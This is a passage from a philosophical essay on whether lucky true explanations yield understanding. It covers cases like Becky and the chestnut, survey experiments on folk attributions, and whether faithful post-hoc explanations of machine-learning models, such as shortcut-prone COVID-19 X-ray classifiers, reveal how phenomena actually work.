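| If he heats the anvil tomorrow and misses, will the chestnut stay whole? | Yes | No |
| If he had heated the anvil today and missed, would this chestnut have stayed whole? | Yes | No |

Becky is right about how the shattering depended on the blow. Most of her mistakes are about other chestnuts. Her last answer is wrong about this one, but only about what would have happened on a hot anvil, and the anvil was cold. By Grimm's account of grasping, she seems to have a good grasp of what the hammer did. So his verdict that she doesn't understand must rest on his separate requirement that her explanation not be true by luck.

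We can also change Becky's surroundings after the event. Suppose she sees a hammer shatter a chestnut on Monday, in a village where nobody has ever heated an anvil to burst one. Everyone can agree that she understands why it shattered. On Tuesday, all the village blacksmiths secretly start bursting chestnuts on heated anvils. From then on, she would wrongly explain almost every chestnut that she takes to be like Monday's. If understanding requires the ability to explain all such cases, she no longer understands why Monday's chestnut shattered, although nothing has changed in her mind or in what happened on Monday.

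Boyd could answer that only her surroundings on Monday count. But then the objection to the original Becky is just that she could easily have been wrong when she formed her belief, and her inability to explain other chestnuts doesn't strengthen it.

The condition also favours people who don't generalise. Another visitor to the shop might see what Becky sees and draw the same conclusion, but have no opinion about any other chestnut. He takes no other case to be similar, so he can't fail to explain one. It would be strange if that made him understand the event better than Becky does.

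Still, learning an explanation's scope can improve the explanation. The title of the 1984 paper describes a material with long-range order but no translational symmetry. Its atoms are arranged in an orderly way over long distances, but the arrangement doesn't repeat at regular intervals. Ordinary crystals have long-range order too. If this shared order is what makes the patterns sharp, then physicists learned from quasicrystals that salt's sharp pattern doesn't depend on repetition as such. On that reading, the old explanation was narrower than people had thought, and it also cited a more specific feature than the pattern required.

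Boyd doesn't give enough detail to settle whether Claudius has anything similar to learn from Livia's house. The two fires started in different ways, so learning about sparks in her basement wouldn't change his account of the wires in Nero's walls. But if he thinks that any faulty breaker box would overheat the wires, he doesn't know that Nero's fire depended on the box being old. His ignorance of scope is then a defect in his grasp of that fire. If he knows how old boxes fail and merely assumes that the whole neighbourhood has them, he is mistaken only about the other houses.

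Linnemann and Michels (2026) argue in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping* that scientific understanding often involves being aware of a model's limitations. This makes sense for a physicist who uses one model for many materials and needs to know where it will fail. It gives less support to Boyd, since Becky and Claudius are each trying to understand a single event.

### Hills and Sliwa on Becky

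Alison Hills thinks a person understands why something is so if they have "cognitive control" over the connection between a fact and its explanation. She lists six abilities that this control involves, and thinks a person can have it by luck. In an example modelled on Kvanvig's Comanche reader, a pupil happens to get the only accurate history textbook in her class, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil doesn't know why Stalin was evil but may understand why, because she can draw that conclusion from the reasons for it and do the same in similar cases.

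Becky has at least part of this control. If we tell her that a heavy hammer is about to hit a chestnut squarely, she will correctly predict that the chestnut will shatter, whether or not the anvil is hot. But if we show her the fragments and ask for the cause, she will nearly always be wrong in that shop. If cognitive control includes working back from an outcome to its cause in similar cases, Hills needs to say which cases count as similar. Becky has full control only if chestnuts on hot anvils don't count. Given Hills's tolerance of luck, excluding them seems the natural way to read her account, and on that reading Becky understands.

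Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends the received view instead. She argues that it is contradictory, not just awkward, to say that someone understands why but doesn't know why. "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" also sounds wrong, but it makes sense after "if", because it may be raining without my knowing. "If Becky understands why the chestnut shattered but doesn't know why, then there is something she doesn't know" sounds wrong even with the "if".

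Even if she is right, Becky might have both understanding and knowledge, or neither. In cases like that of Hills's pupil, Sliwa prefers to say that the person has both. She compares them to a case of evidential luck where a detective spots a tiny clue only because a spider walks across it. Without the clue, the detective would have charged the wrong man, but she surely knows who committed the murder. Sliwa suggests that the detective's way of forming her belief includes the particular clue she found, so a belief formed that way could not easily have been false.

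Boyd objects that the detective was never in danger of believing anything false about the clue, whereas someone who picks up the wrong book will believe what it says. But the detective was in danger of believing something false about who committed the murder, and that is the belief we are assessing, so Sliwa's comparison survives this objection.

Including Becky's particular evidence in how she formed her belief doesn't make the belief safe, though. The pupil would have read something different in another book, and the detective would have seen less without the spider, but Becky would have seen a hammer touch a chestnut and the chestnut fly apart whether the anvil was hot or cold. Sliwa doesn't discuss Becky, and she leaves it to a theory of knowledge to explain how fake barns differ from lucky evidence. If the driver among the façades doesn't know that he sees a barn, Becky presumably doesn't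 know why the chestnut shattered, and on Sliwa's view she doesn't understand why either. If the driver does know, Becky probably both knows and understands.

A defender of the received view can deny that Becky understands and still explain why she seems to. Sliwa suggests that when a surgeon reads about a new drug in the only accurate journal in a stack, we may be crediting her with understanding medicine in general rather than why this drug works. Becky likewise knows a good deal about what hammers do to nuts. But the suggestion fits her case less well, because the general knowledge she applies is correct and describes what happened to this chestnut.

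In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira argues that a person can understand without knowing, and that the linguistic evidence can be reconciled with this. Belkoniene needs an account like this to say that Becky understands why the chestnut shattered but doesn't know why.

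## What people say when asked about lucky understanding

Grimm thinks Becky doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, and Belkoniene thinks she does. Arguments about such cases rely on how a case strikes the person considering it. Grimm appeals to what "we're tempted to say", and psychologists can check whether other people are tempted to say the same. *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, published online in 2016) reports five experiments on cases that Kvanvig and Grimm had used.

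People might count luck against both knowledge and understanding, as Grimm does in Becky's case, or against knowledge alone, as Kvanvig does. They might also count it against understanding alone, which nobody seems to defend, or against neither. Wilkenfeld and colleagues argue that any of these four patterns would be a sensible way to use "know" and "understand". If we call people knowers to pick out who would be right in similar circumstances, we shouldn't apply the word to people who are right by luck. If we say that someone understands in order to praise how well her beliefs fit together, luck that she couldn't have detected shouldn't matter. So we have to ask people to find out which pattern they follow.

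### Becky, sober and drugged

The participants in the first experiment were 154 adults in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read one of four stories about Becky and a blacksmith called John. In every story, Becky concludes that a hammer made a chestnut explode.

- In the ordinary story, John usually hits each chestnut just before the hot anvil would burst it, and he does so while Becky watches.
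- In the lucky-environment story, he usually hits each chestnut just after it bursts. This once he swings a few milliseconds early, and the hammer does the work.
- In the hallucination story, the hammer breaks the chestnut as usual, but Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant. Her hallucination happens to match what is going on in front of her.
- In the false-belief story, the heat bursts the chestnut and Becky is wrong.

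Each participant then rated one sentence, either "Becky knows why the chestnut exploded" or "Becky understands why the chestnut exploded", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Becky's ratings for knowing and understanding were high in the ordinary story and very low when she was wrong. The lucky environment didn't significantly lower either rating, while the hallucination lowered both to about the middle of the scale. The two ratings didn't differ significantly in any of the four stories.

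Each average came from only about twenty people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also excluded 132 people who got at least one comprehension question wrong, though they say that including them doesn't change the pattern. In a second experiment, 46 new participants read one of the two lucky stories and rated both sentences, so anyone who saw a difference between knowing and understanding could show it. The two ratings matched again. In a variant that replaced "why" with "that", ratings for Becky in the lucky environment averaged 6.62 for knowing and 6.50 for understanding, and ratings for the hallucinating Becky averaged 4.22 and 4.33.

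These participants roughly agreed with Pritchard about understanding. But they treated knowledge in the same way, and he thinks environmental luck destroys knowledge.

Khalifa pointed out to the researchers that the hallucination breaks the connection between the chestnut and Becky's belief, but also makes her way of forming beliefs a bad one. People may have been less willing to say she understands just because she was drugged.

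### Swampman and the Comanche reader

Kvanvig also discusses Richard Foley's example of a man assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, who has many true beliefs. Kvanvig thinks this Swampman understands things without knowing them. In the third experiment, 80 people read about either Swampman or a man who had learned the same beliefs in the usual way. Both men could explain how oddities in Mercury's orbit follow from general relativity. Swampman's ratings were only slightly lower than the other man's, and participants again gave him about as much knowledge as understanding.

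Swampman did better than the hallucinating Becky, even though no fact about Mercury ever influenced him. This may be because his story dwells on how much he can explain, whereas Becky has a single belief about a chestnut.

The fourth experiment used Kvanvig's Comanche reader, here called Rebecca. She reaches for an inaccurate book, somebody else takes it, and she settles for the only accurate one on the shelf. The 82 participants rated whether she knew and understood *why* the Comanche dominated the plains, and whether she knew and understood the *history* of their dominance. Luck made no significant difference to any of the four ratings. Participants rated her knowledge higher than her understanding in both the lucky and the non-lucky cases.

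In the fifth experiment, with 98 participants, Rebecca's book was written by someone who had hallucinated everything in it, but by coincidence it was all true. Rebecca herself was sober, which partly answers Khalifa's worry about Becky. This luck lowered the ratings for knowing why, understanding why and understanding the history, but didn't significantly lower the rating for knowing the history. So in the only case where luck affected knowledge and understanding differently, it lowered the rating for understanding more, the reverse of what Kvanvig's view predicts.

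That separation looks fragile, since it lost some of its statistical support when the researchers included people who had failed the comprehension questions. They also asked 107 people to choose whether Rebecca "really" knew or understood, or only thought she did. For the reader of the hallucinated book, answers split almost evenly on every question. So neither Grimm, who denies that a very similar reader understands, nor Kvanvig can claim that most people agree with him.

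### Philosophers and everyone else

Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, asked whether philosophers answer differently from other people. They recruited non-philosophers through Mechanical Turk and philosophers through philosophy blogs. Of 582 people, 448 finished the survey and passed the comprehension questions. Each participant read either the lucky or the ordinary version of one of four stories.

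Two of the pairs concerned understanding. In one, a householder, like Ernie, asks the only real fire officer among party guests in uniform. In the other, Kate wants to know what caused a chemical reaction and happens to pick up the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with. Participants rated, again from 1 to 7, whether each woman understood why the event happened, and then whether she knew *that* faulty wiring or oxygen was the cause.

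Across all participants, luck made no significant difference to ratings of understanding or knowledge. Ratings of the householder's understanding averaged 5.26 with luck and 5.42 without it, and ratings of the householder's knowledge averaged 5.52 and 5.84. Ratings of Kate's understanding averaged 5.66 with luck and 5.57 without it, and ratings of her knowledge averaged 5.28 and 5.68. The researchers then combined the two pairs and divided the participants by philosophical education and by self-rated expertise in epistemology.

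| Participants | Understands why, with luck | Understands why, without luck | Knows the cause, with luck | Knows the cause, without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postgraduate degree in philosophy | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Master's degree or doctorate in philosophy | 5.35 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 5.49 |
| Low self-rated expertise (133 people) | 5.67 | 5.80 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Moderate self-rated expertise (61 people) | 5.58 | 4.65 | 5.50 | 5.24 |
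| High self-rated expertise (24 people) | 4.64 | 5.85 | 3.55 | 5.38 |

People with a postgraduate degree in philosophy answered roughly in line with Pritchard's view: luck lowered their ratings of knowledge but did not affect their ratings of understanding. Carter and colleagues say this fits the view that understanding, unlike knowledge, is an achievement that is compatible with environmental luck. However, the evidence is weak. Luck lowered knowledge ratings by 0.76 among these philosophers and by 0.21 among everyone else, but the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.23). The philosophers also tended to agree, though weakly, that the lucky person knew the cause.

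The self-described experts in epistemology answered more like Grimm. Luck lowered their ratings of understanding by 1.21 points and their ratings of knowledge by 1.83. Carter and colleagues suggest that these people had absorbed the received view. But the other philosophers may have absorbed the textbook verdict on the barn façades, in which case their answers would also reflect their education. There were only 24 experts, so a few unusual answers could have moved the averages a lot. People with moderate expertise rated understanding almost a point higher when luck was involved, which none of the theories in this debate predicts.

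The other two pairs of stories concerned knowing how to do something. Charlie picks up the only accurate manual on changing a lightbulb, and Kenneth gets instructions from the only real expert at a kite club. For these stories, luck did affect the philosophers' ratings of factual knowledge significantly more than other people's. Strangely, participants as a whole rated both men's know-how higher when they had been lucky (5.80 against 4.93 for Charlie, and 5.16 against 4.41 for Kenneth).

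The researchers suspect that people who answer two questions in a row exaggerate the contrast between them. If so, this could also have distorted the answers about understanding. Pavese, Henne and Beddor later reported experiments in which luck did seem to undermine knowing how (*Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, 2023).

### Which kinds of luck the stories contain

The two studies make slightly different comparisons. Wilkenfeld and colleagues compared understanding why with knowing *why*, while Carter and colleagues compared it with knowing *that* something was the cause. A gap in the second study might therefore reflect the difference between "why" and "that". The stories also involve different kinds of luck.

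| Story | Kind of luck | Effect on "understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Becky and the early swing | Environmental | None detected |
| Becky's hallucination | Intervening | Fell to the middle of the scale |
| Swampman | Intervening, in an extreme form | Slightly lower |
| Rebecca's lucky choice of book | Environmental, or only evidential | None detected |
| Rebecca and the hallucinating author | Intervening | Lower |
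| The householder and the fire officer | Environmental, or only evidential | None detected |
| Kate and the tampered instruments | Environmental, or only evidential | None detected |

The entries that say "or only evidential" follow Khalifa's argument about Ernie. If that argument is right, the luck in those stories should harm neither knowledge nor understanding. Becky's early swing is the only story in which a different cause could easily have produced the same evidence. It is therefore the only test of the kind of environmental luck that Khalifa and Boyd think destroys understanding, and that luck did not trouble participants.

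Carter and colleagues find that story odd because the hammer breaks the chestnut only when John's trick goes wrong, whereas a fire officer who tells the truth is doing what he normally does. They aren't sure whether this matters, but it makes the result a narrow basis for any conclusion about environmental luck, because nobody in either study read a story like Khalifa's firefighter case, in which two independent faults occur and nothing odd happens to the one that starts the fire.

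### Rating the person or the explanation

Participants may have been judging how good an explanation was instead of whether the person understood. Earlier experiments suggest that the quality of an explanation matters a great deal to people. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, told 99 people about Edward, a student who learns in stages why the dinosaurs died out. At first he has no idea, and then he learns that an asteroid was responsible but can't say how. Next he learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing. Finally, he can also say why other asteroids caused no extinction. Ratings of his knowledge and understanding both rose at every stage, but from the second stage on, people rated his understanding lower than his knowledge.

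So people don't simply treat "knows why" and "understands why" as the same phrase, which makes it more informative that the two ratings moved together when luck varied. It also means that participants who gave high ratings for understanding might largely have been rating the explanation. But participants can't have been rating only the explanation, because it was the same in the lucky and ordinary versions of each story, and luck lowered the ratings in both stories involving hallucinations.

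Carter and colleagues had no story of that kind, so their results are harder to interpret. Kate learns that oxygen caused the reaction, but not how. According to Pritchard, a chemist who knows only this does not understand the reaction. Participants still rated Kate's understanding at 5.57 in the ordinary version, but many may just have been giving her credit for the right answer.

In another of the earlier experiments, 65 people read about eight characters, each knowing more about computers than the last, and rated how willing they would be to consult each one about a technical problem. Their willingness correlated more closely with their ratings of the character's understanding (0.74 on average) than with their ratings of the character's knowledge (0.68). This suggests it would have been better to ask the people who read about Becky whether they would consult her about the next chestnut,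 but nobody did. They might well have said no, since she would probably be wrong in John's shop, while still saying that she understood this one.

The two kinds of judgement may also be hard to separate. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found evidence that people's judgements about whether something is an explanation depend on their judgements about who understands.

### What the answers are evidence of

Nobody appears to have repeated either study's questions about lucky understanding, and the later large studies concern knowledge. In *Registered Replication Report* (2024), many laboratories retested an earlier finding about luck and knowledge across cultures. The size of the effect varied from story to story, perhaps because people's answers depend partly on irrelevant details, such as what the protagonist is like. Comparisons of Becky with Rebecca or Swampman therefore call for caution. Caution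 is also needed because Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested only people in the United States. The Geography of Philosophy Project has studied concepts of knowledge and understanding in eight regions, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions*. Work of that kind could show whether Americans are typical.

Some philosophers take the survey answers as evidence about understanding itself. Hannon argues that luck doesn't separate understanding from knowledge, citing the experiments on Becky and Rebecca and a study in which ordinary people said that drivers among barn façades know what they are looking at. Wilkenfeld and colleagues are a little more cautious. They say that anyone who wants to refine a concept has to start from the one people have, and that philosophers who appeal to how a case seems invite a check on whether it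 seems that way to others.

On the other view, the answers show only how people use a word, and a good theory may correct them. Carter and colleagues quote J. L. Austin's remark that ordinary language has the first word but not the last. Timothy Williamson adds that untrained judgement may be free of theoretical bias but is often sloppy. Someone paid thirty cents to read a story may read it quickly and miss that Becky would have been wrong on almost any other occasion.

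But it is hard to show that philosophers judge such cases better. We seem able to check a philosophical intuition only against other intuitions, not against a measurement, as we can with eyesight. Philosophers' intuitions may also reflect theories they already hold. Carter and colleagues therefore claim only that trained people are more likely to notice subtle differences between cases.

Answers also depend on the form of the question. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries on whether people demand more evidence for knowledge when more is at stake. They did when asked how much evidence someone would need before she knew, but not when the story fixed her evidence and they were asked whether she knew. All the stories about lucky understanding take the second form. People might give less generous answers if asked what Becky would have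 to rule out before she understood.

The surveys are a problem for Kvanvig's argument from the Comanche reader, because participants didn't see the contrast he draws from that case. But he also argues from his theory of what understanding is, and that theory could be right even if most people use "know" more loosely than he does.

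## The chest X-ray classifier and what a model's explanation shows about the world

In the cases so far, people got their explanations from a book, a fire officer or the remains of a fire. Scientists now often get them from machine-learning models. They train a model to predict something, such as whether a patient has a disease, and then use other software to find out which features of the data the model relies on. Those features may not explain the disease, even if the model predicts well. The question here is whether the scientist understands the disease. Whether the model understands anything is a separate question.

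In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks relied on.

### Markers, shoulders and image edges

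In their first dataset, the 408 images of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" when the team's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), announced the results. Any difference between the two sources, even one irrelevant to the disease, perfectly separates the infected from the uninfected, so a network can do well by learning to recognise where an image came from.

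The researchers scored each network by how often it ranked a random infected patient's image above a random uninfected patient's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. They then tested the networks on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

| Source of the training images | Score on new images from the same source | Score on images from the other source |
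|---|---|---|
| American hospital, papers and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals in one region of Spain | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say that the first networks lost half their performance. That fits the scores if performance means the advantage over guessing, which fell from 0.492 to 0.26. Simpler networks showed the same gap, and the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

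To find out what the networks were using, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the laterality markers that show which side of the patient is which. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in those last three places.

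The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping them between one image of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's estimated odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. For the infected patient, the odds fell from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's odds by more than the marker did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds by more.

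These figures come from one pair of images, but a different edit had a similar effect. Infected patients' shoulders tended to appear at the top of the image. When the researchers moved the shoulders there in an uninfected patient's image, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold but stayed below 1%.

The networks may also have used real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another system to make uninfected images look infected, and it clouded the lungs as well as altering the markers. But they think only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of that performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of what remained could have come from irrelevant features the two datasets shared, such as how patients were positioned. They inferred the minority share without measuring how much each feature contributed.

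### What reliability and faithfulness check

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the X-ray study in a more general argument. A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained model that someone produces afterwards with a separate method, as the team did with its saliency maps. Oh and Jin distinguish three things:

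- *f* is the phenomenon, treated as a function from inputs to outcomes.
- *h\** is the trained model, which approximates *f*.
- *g\** is the explanation, which approximates *h\**. A method *E* produces it from the model, so *g\** = *E*(*h\**).

They write this as a chain, *f* ← *h\** ← *g\**. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. In the X-ray study, the phenomenon *f* is the relation between chest images and infection, the model *h\** is the network, and the explanation *g\** is the saliency map.

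Scientists can check each link. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match actual outcomes, and scientists measure it by comparing diagnoses with test results. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes. If a map indicates that the network relied on a marker, and swapping the marker changes the output, the map is faithful on that point.

But the scientist wants to know how the phenomenon itself works. Oh and Jin call this its structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Their main claim is that the reliability and faithfulness checks cannot establish this structure, even together, because reliability depends only on outcomes and faithfulness depends only on the model. Better predictions or more detailed descriptions of the network would not change this.

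Oh and Jin distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way the phenomenon could work, from a how-actually explanation, which describes the way it does work. They think a reliable model and a faithful explanation can suggest a how-possibly explanation but can't justify a how-actually one. Even deciding whether a suggestion is worth pursuing takes background knowledge, because a saliency map highlights a marker and a cloudy lung in the same way, and only someone who knows about lungs can tell which might matter.

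### Three ways for a model to be right

Oh and Jin defend their claim with three cases, in which the model agrees with the phenomenon over a wider and wider range.

Testing showed that the X-ray networks relied on markers that were correlated with infection only in the training data. As a result, the networks did worse at new hospitals.

In the second case, the irrelevant feature occurs with the disease everywhere that anyone can test. Suppose that sick patients always sit differently for their X-rays, and that one model detects disease in the lungs while another detects posture. The models make the same predictions about every available patient, so no check based on their test records can distinguish them. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the records stay identical unless some new patients have the disease without the posture or the posture without the disease, which would put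 us back in the first case.

A single sick patient who sat like a healthy one would show whether the classifier detects disease or posture. The example assumes that nobody will come across such a patient, so researchers would have to devise a test. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward where staff position every patient identically. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

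A faithful explanation would still be useful here, because it would show that one model relies on the lungs and the other on posture, and any radiologist could tell which is evidence of disease. DeGrave and colleagues can therefore recommend such explanations as a safeguard without contradicting Oh and Jin's argument, since the radiologist supplies the missing knowledge. Automated searches for shortcuts also depend on human knowledge, because somebody first has to suspect that a feature such as image sharpness or contrast might matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that detectors for these two features found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public X-ray collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

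The third case removes irrelevant features. The model is right on every possible input, but it may still produce its answers by a different process from the phenomenon's. Computing a factorial, an example Sullivan uses for another purpose, shows how. To find 7!, one program keeps a running product as it counts down, while another works down from 7 to 1 before multiplying anything. Both give 5,040, and they agree on every other input. If a natural process worked like the first program, an accurate description of the second would misdescribe that process, even though both programs would predict its results perfectly.

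However, perfect agreement may show more than Oh and Jin allow. Suppose a model's input is the dose of a drug and its output is a patient's blood pressure. If the model is right about every dose, including doses that an experimenter chooses, it correctly predicts how blood pressure would change if the dose changed, which is part of the phenomenon's counterfactual organisation. It does not show how the drug has its effect. X-rays are different because the image is an effect of the disease, so editing the image does not affect the patient.

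### The scientist who gets the right model

Oh and Jin grant that a scientist in the third case can form a true belief about the phenomenon from a faithful explanation of her model, if the model happens to work the way the phenomenon does. But they deny that she knows what she believes. Another scientist could have an equally reliable model and an equally faithful explanation, and come to believe something false because her model works differently. They say the first scientist is right only by luck, because she happened to be given the matching model.

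Oh and Jin draw a conclusion only about knowledge. The rest of this analysis goes beyond their paper by asking what kind of luck the scientist has and whether it also prevents understanding.

A scientist who thinks that markers or posture explain COVID-19 doesn't understand the disease on any factive view, because her explanation is false. Her problem isn't luck. The scientist with the matching model has a true explanation, and we can suppose that she grasps it. Whether she understands the disease depends partly on why her model matches, and there are several possible reasons.

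| Why her model matches | Closest earlier case | Kind of luck |
|---|---|---|
| Many structures would have predicted equally well, and training happened to produce the right one | The Comanche book whose author made everything up | Intervening |
| The model's builders had good evidence about the mechanism, but she could easily have picked up a model whose builders had none | The one accurate Comanche textbook on a shelf of bad ones | Environmental, or only evidential |
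| The phenomenon could easily have had another mechanism with the same outcomes, and she would have had the same model | Fiona, who never ruled out the grounding wire | Environmental |

Kvanvig would say the scientist understands in all three versions. Pritchard would presumably deny it only in the first. Grimm would deny it in the first and third, but in the second he could say she both knows and understands, as he says of the reader with an expert's book. Khalifa requires her to be able to rule out rival explanations, and she can't do that by checking only reliability and faithfulness.

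The first version is the hardest to classify. The phenomenon produced the data from which the model learned, whereas whoever wrote the invented book had no contact with the Comanche. The breaker box likewise produced Fiona's evidence, even though that evidence fitted two causes equally well. But the data would have fitted a model with the wrong structure just as well, so they don't explain why this model has the right one. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a connection to the mechanism has to say whether a connection through its outcomes is enough.

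Even if Oh and Jin are right that the scientist lacks knowledge, it doesn't follow that she lacks understanding. That conclusion needs a further premise, either that understanding-why is a kind of knowledge or that her kind of luck rules out both knowledge and understanding. Philosophers dispute each of these premises. She may even have knowledge in the second version, where her luck may be only in her evidence.

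### Link uncertainty

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, is more hopeful about what scientists can learn from opaque models. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the model's opacity matters much less.

She draws a comparison with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This gives a how-possibly explanation of segregated cities, since it shows that mild individual preferences could produce them without institutional racism. Later empirical work was needed to find out whether they did so in real cities, and it provided some limited support. People could understand the explanation without knowing how a computer would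 carry out Schelling's rule, or even whether he had used one.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so there is little link uncertainty.
- "Deep patient" predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests to Sullivan that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. Link uncertainty is higher here.
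- A third network guesses sexual orientation from faces. Shown five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its designers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, so the link to that theory is very weak.

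The X-ray networks complicate the first of these examples. Doctors know how COVID-19 affects the lungs, just as they know how melanoma looks, but the networks relied on other features. Background knowledge reduces link uncertainty only if it concerns the features the model uses. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she thinks saliency maps can reveal when a model relies on a proxy. But that makes knowledge of the model's workings more important than her main claim suggests.

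In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also denies that a model must resemble a phenomenon to help us understand it. Schelling's checkerboard, for example, isn't like any real city. A photograph with its colours inverted looks less like its subject than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. She argues that a network can likewise be useful if we have a way of translating facts about it into true claims about the world. Oh and Jin use this as evidence for their own view. If a model can perform well without resembling the phenomenon, then its performance isn't evidence of resemblance, and the translation has to come from something other than its performance.

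Both sides therefore want evidence from outside the model, but link uncertainty doesn't settle the question about luck, because a link can exist before anyone has evidence for it. If understanding requires only that the link exist, the scientist with the matching model may already understand. But Sullivan says that Schelling's model didn't enable understanding of actual segregation when he introduced it, because there was no evidence for the link. By that standard, the scientist doesn't understand yet either, even if her explanation is accurate. This standard puts Sullivan closer to Khalifa than to Kvanvig.

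Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Jensen argues that a model can be well grounded in data and have found a real statistical dependency while scientists remain uncertain about the causal mechanism behind it. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The term fits Oh and Jin's second case well, because everyone could be certain that posture predicts the disease in every hospital and still not know why.

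### Reliability without transparency

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a view he calls computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. She doesn't have to know how it works inside. We trust microscopes partly because their makers used the laws of optics and because trained scientists can accept or reject what they see. Durán looks for similar signs of reliability in an algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice surrounding it, and how a research community comes to accept it.

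Durán doesn't think accurate predictions are enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it scored about 0.95 on the same scale as the X-ray networks. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of his face. Knowing which facial features the network used wouldn't have helped, since those features had produced the doubtful classifications.

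Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions. A doctor may be justified in believing a reliable model's diagnosis without knowing how the model arrived at it. They deny only that the model's reliability justifies a claim about mechanism.

Reliabilism suggests an objection to Oh and Jin's argument about luck, though Durán doesn't make it. Oh and Jin say that reliability and faithfulness can't justify the scientist's belief about structure, because both could be present when the belief is false. But the same is true of most good evidence. In normal countryside, people know a barn when they see one, even though a façade would look just the same. If trained models usually shared the structure of what they predict, a reliabilist could say that the scientist formed her belief in a reliable way, even if she couldn't prove it.

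Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends largely on how often models and phenomena share a structure. Oh and Jin, following Sullivan, say that trained models ordinarily work differently from their targets. If they are right, the scientist is in a county full of façades and the objection fails. But their conclusion that she lacks knowledge then rests on this empirical claim as well as on what the two checks measure.

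### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that post-hoc methods only approximate what a model does. Nick Oh replied in an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), that science often advances through approximations, provided that researchers say where the approximations fail and test what they suggest.

His example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best-performing network relied on other cells and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells, and when the researchers measured the tissue, they found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. They checked this with statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index.

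This is a good example of a model suggesting something that researchers then confirmed by other means. But they confirmed only an association. Fat cells might impair nearby hormone-producing cells, as the researchers suspect, or diabetes might change the tissue in a way that brings the two kinds of cell closer together. Oh's earlier paper says the finding contributes to understanding how diabetes develops, but by the standard of his later paper it is still a how-possibly explanation.

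### Building the mechanism into the model

Scientists may be able to avoid the problem by choosing the right kind of model. Suppose designers make an X-ray network measure how cloudy the lungs are and base its diagnosis only on those measurements. If the disease does appear as cloudiness in the lungs, a faithful explanation of the network will describe something real. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) makes the related proposal that constraints drawn from theory can make a network represent its target when an ordinary network would not.

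Oh and Jin give two answers to this reply. First, the constraint is itself a claim about the phenomenon. The designers added the missing premise before training instead of afterwards, and it did not come from reliability or faithfulness. Second, a constraint fixes the structure only down to a certain level of detail. The network has to measure cloudiness, but it can do so in any way that fits the data, and below that level the third case arises again. Designers could specify every detail, but then they would have written the mechanism themselves and learned nothing from the model.

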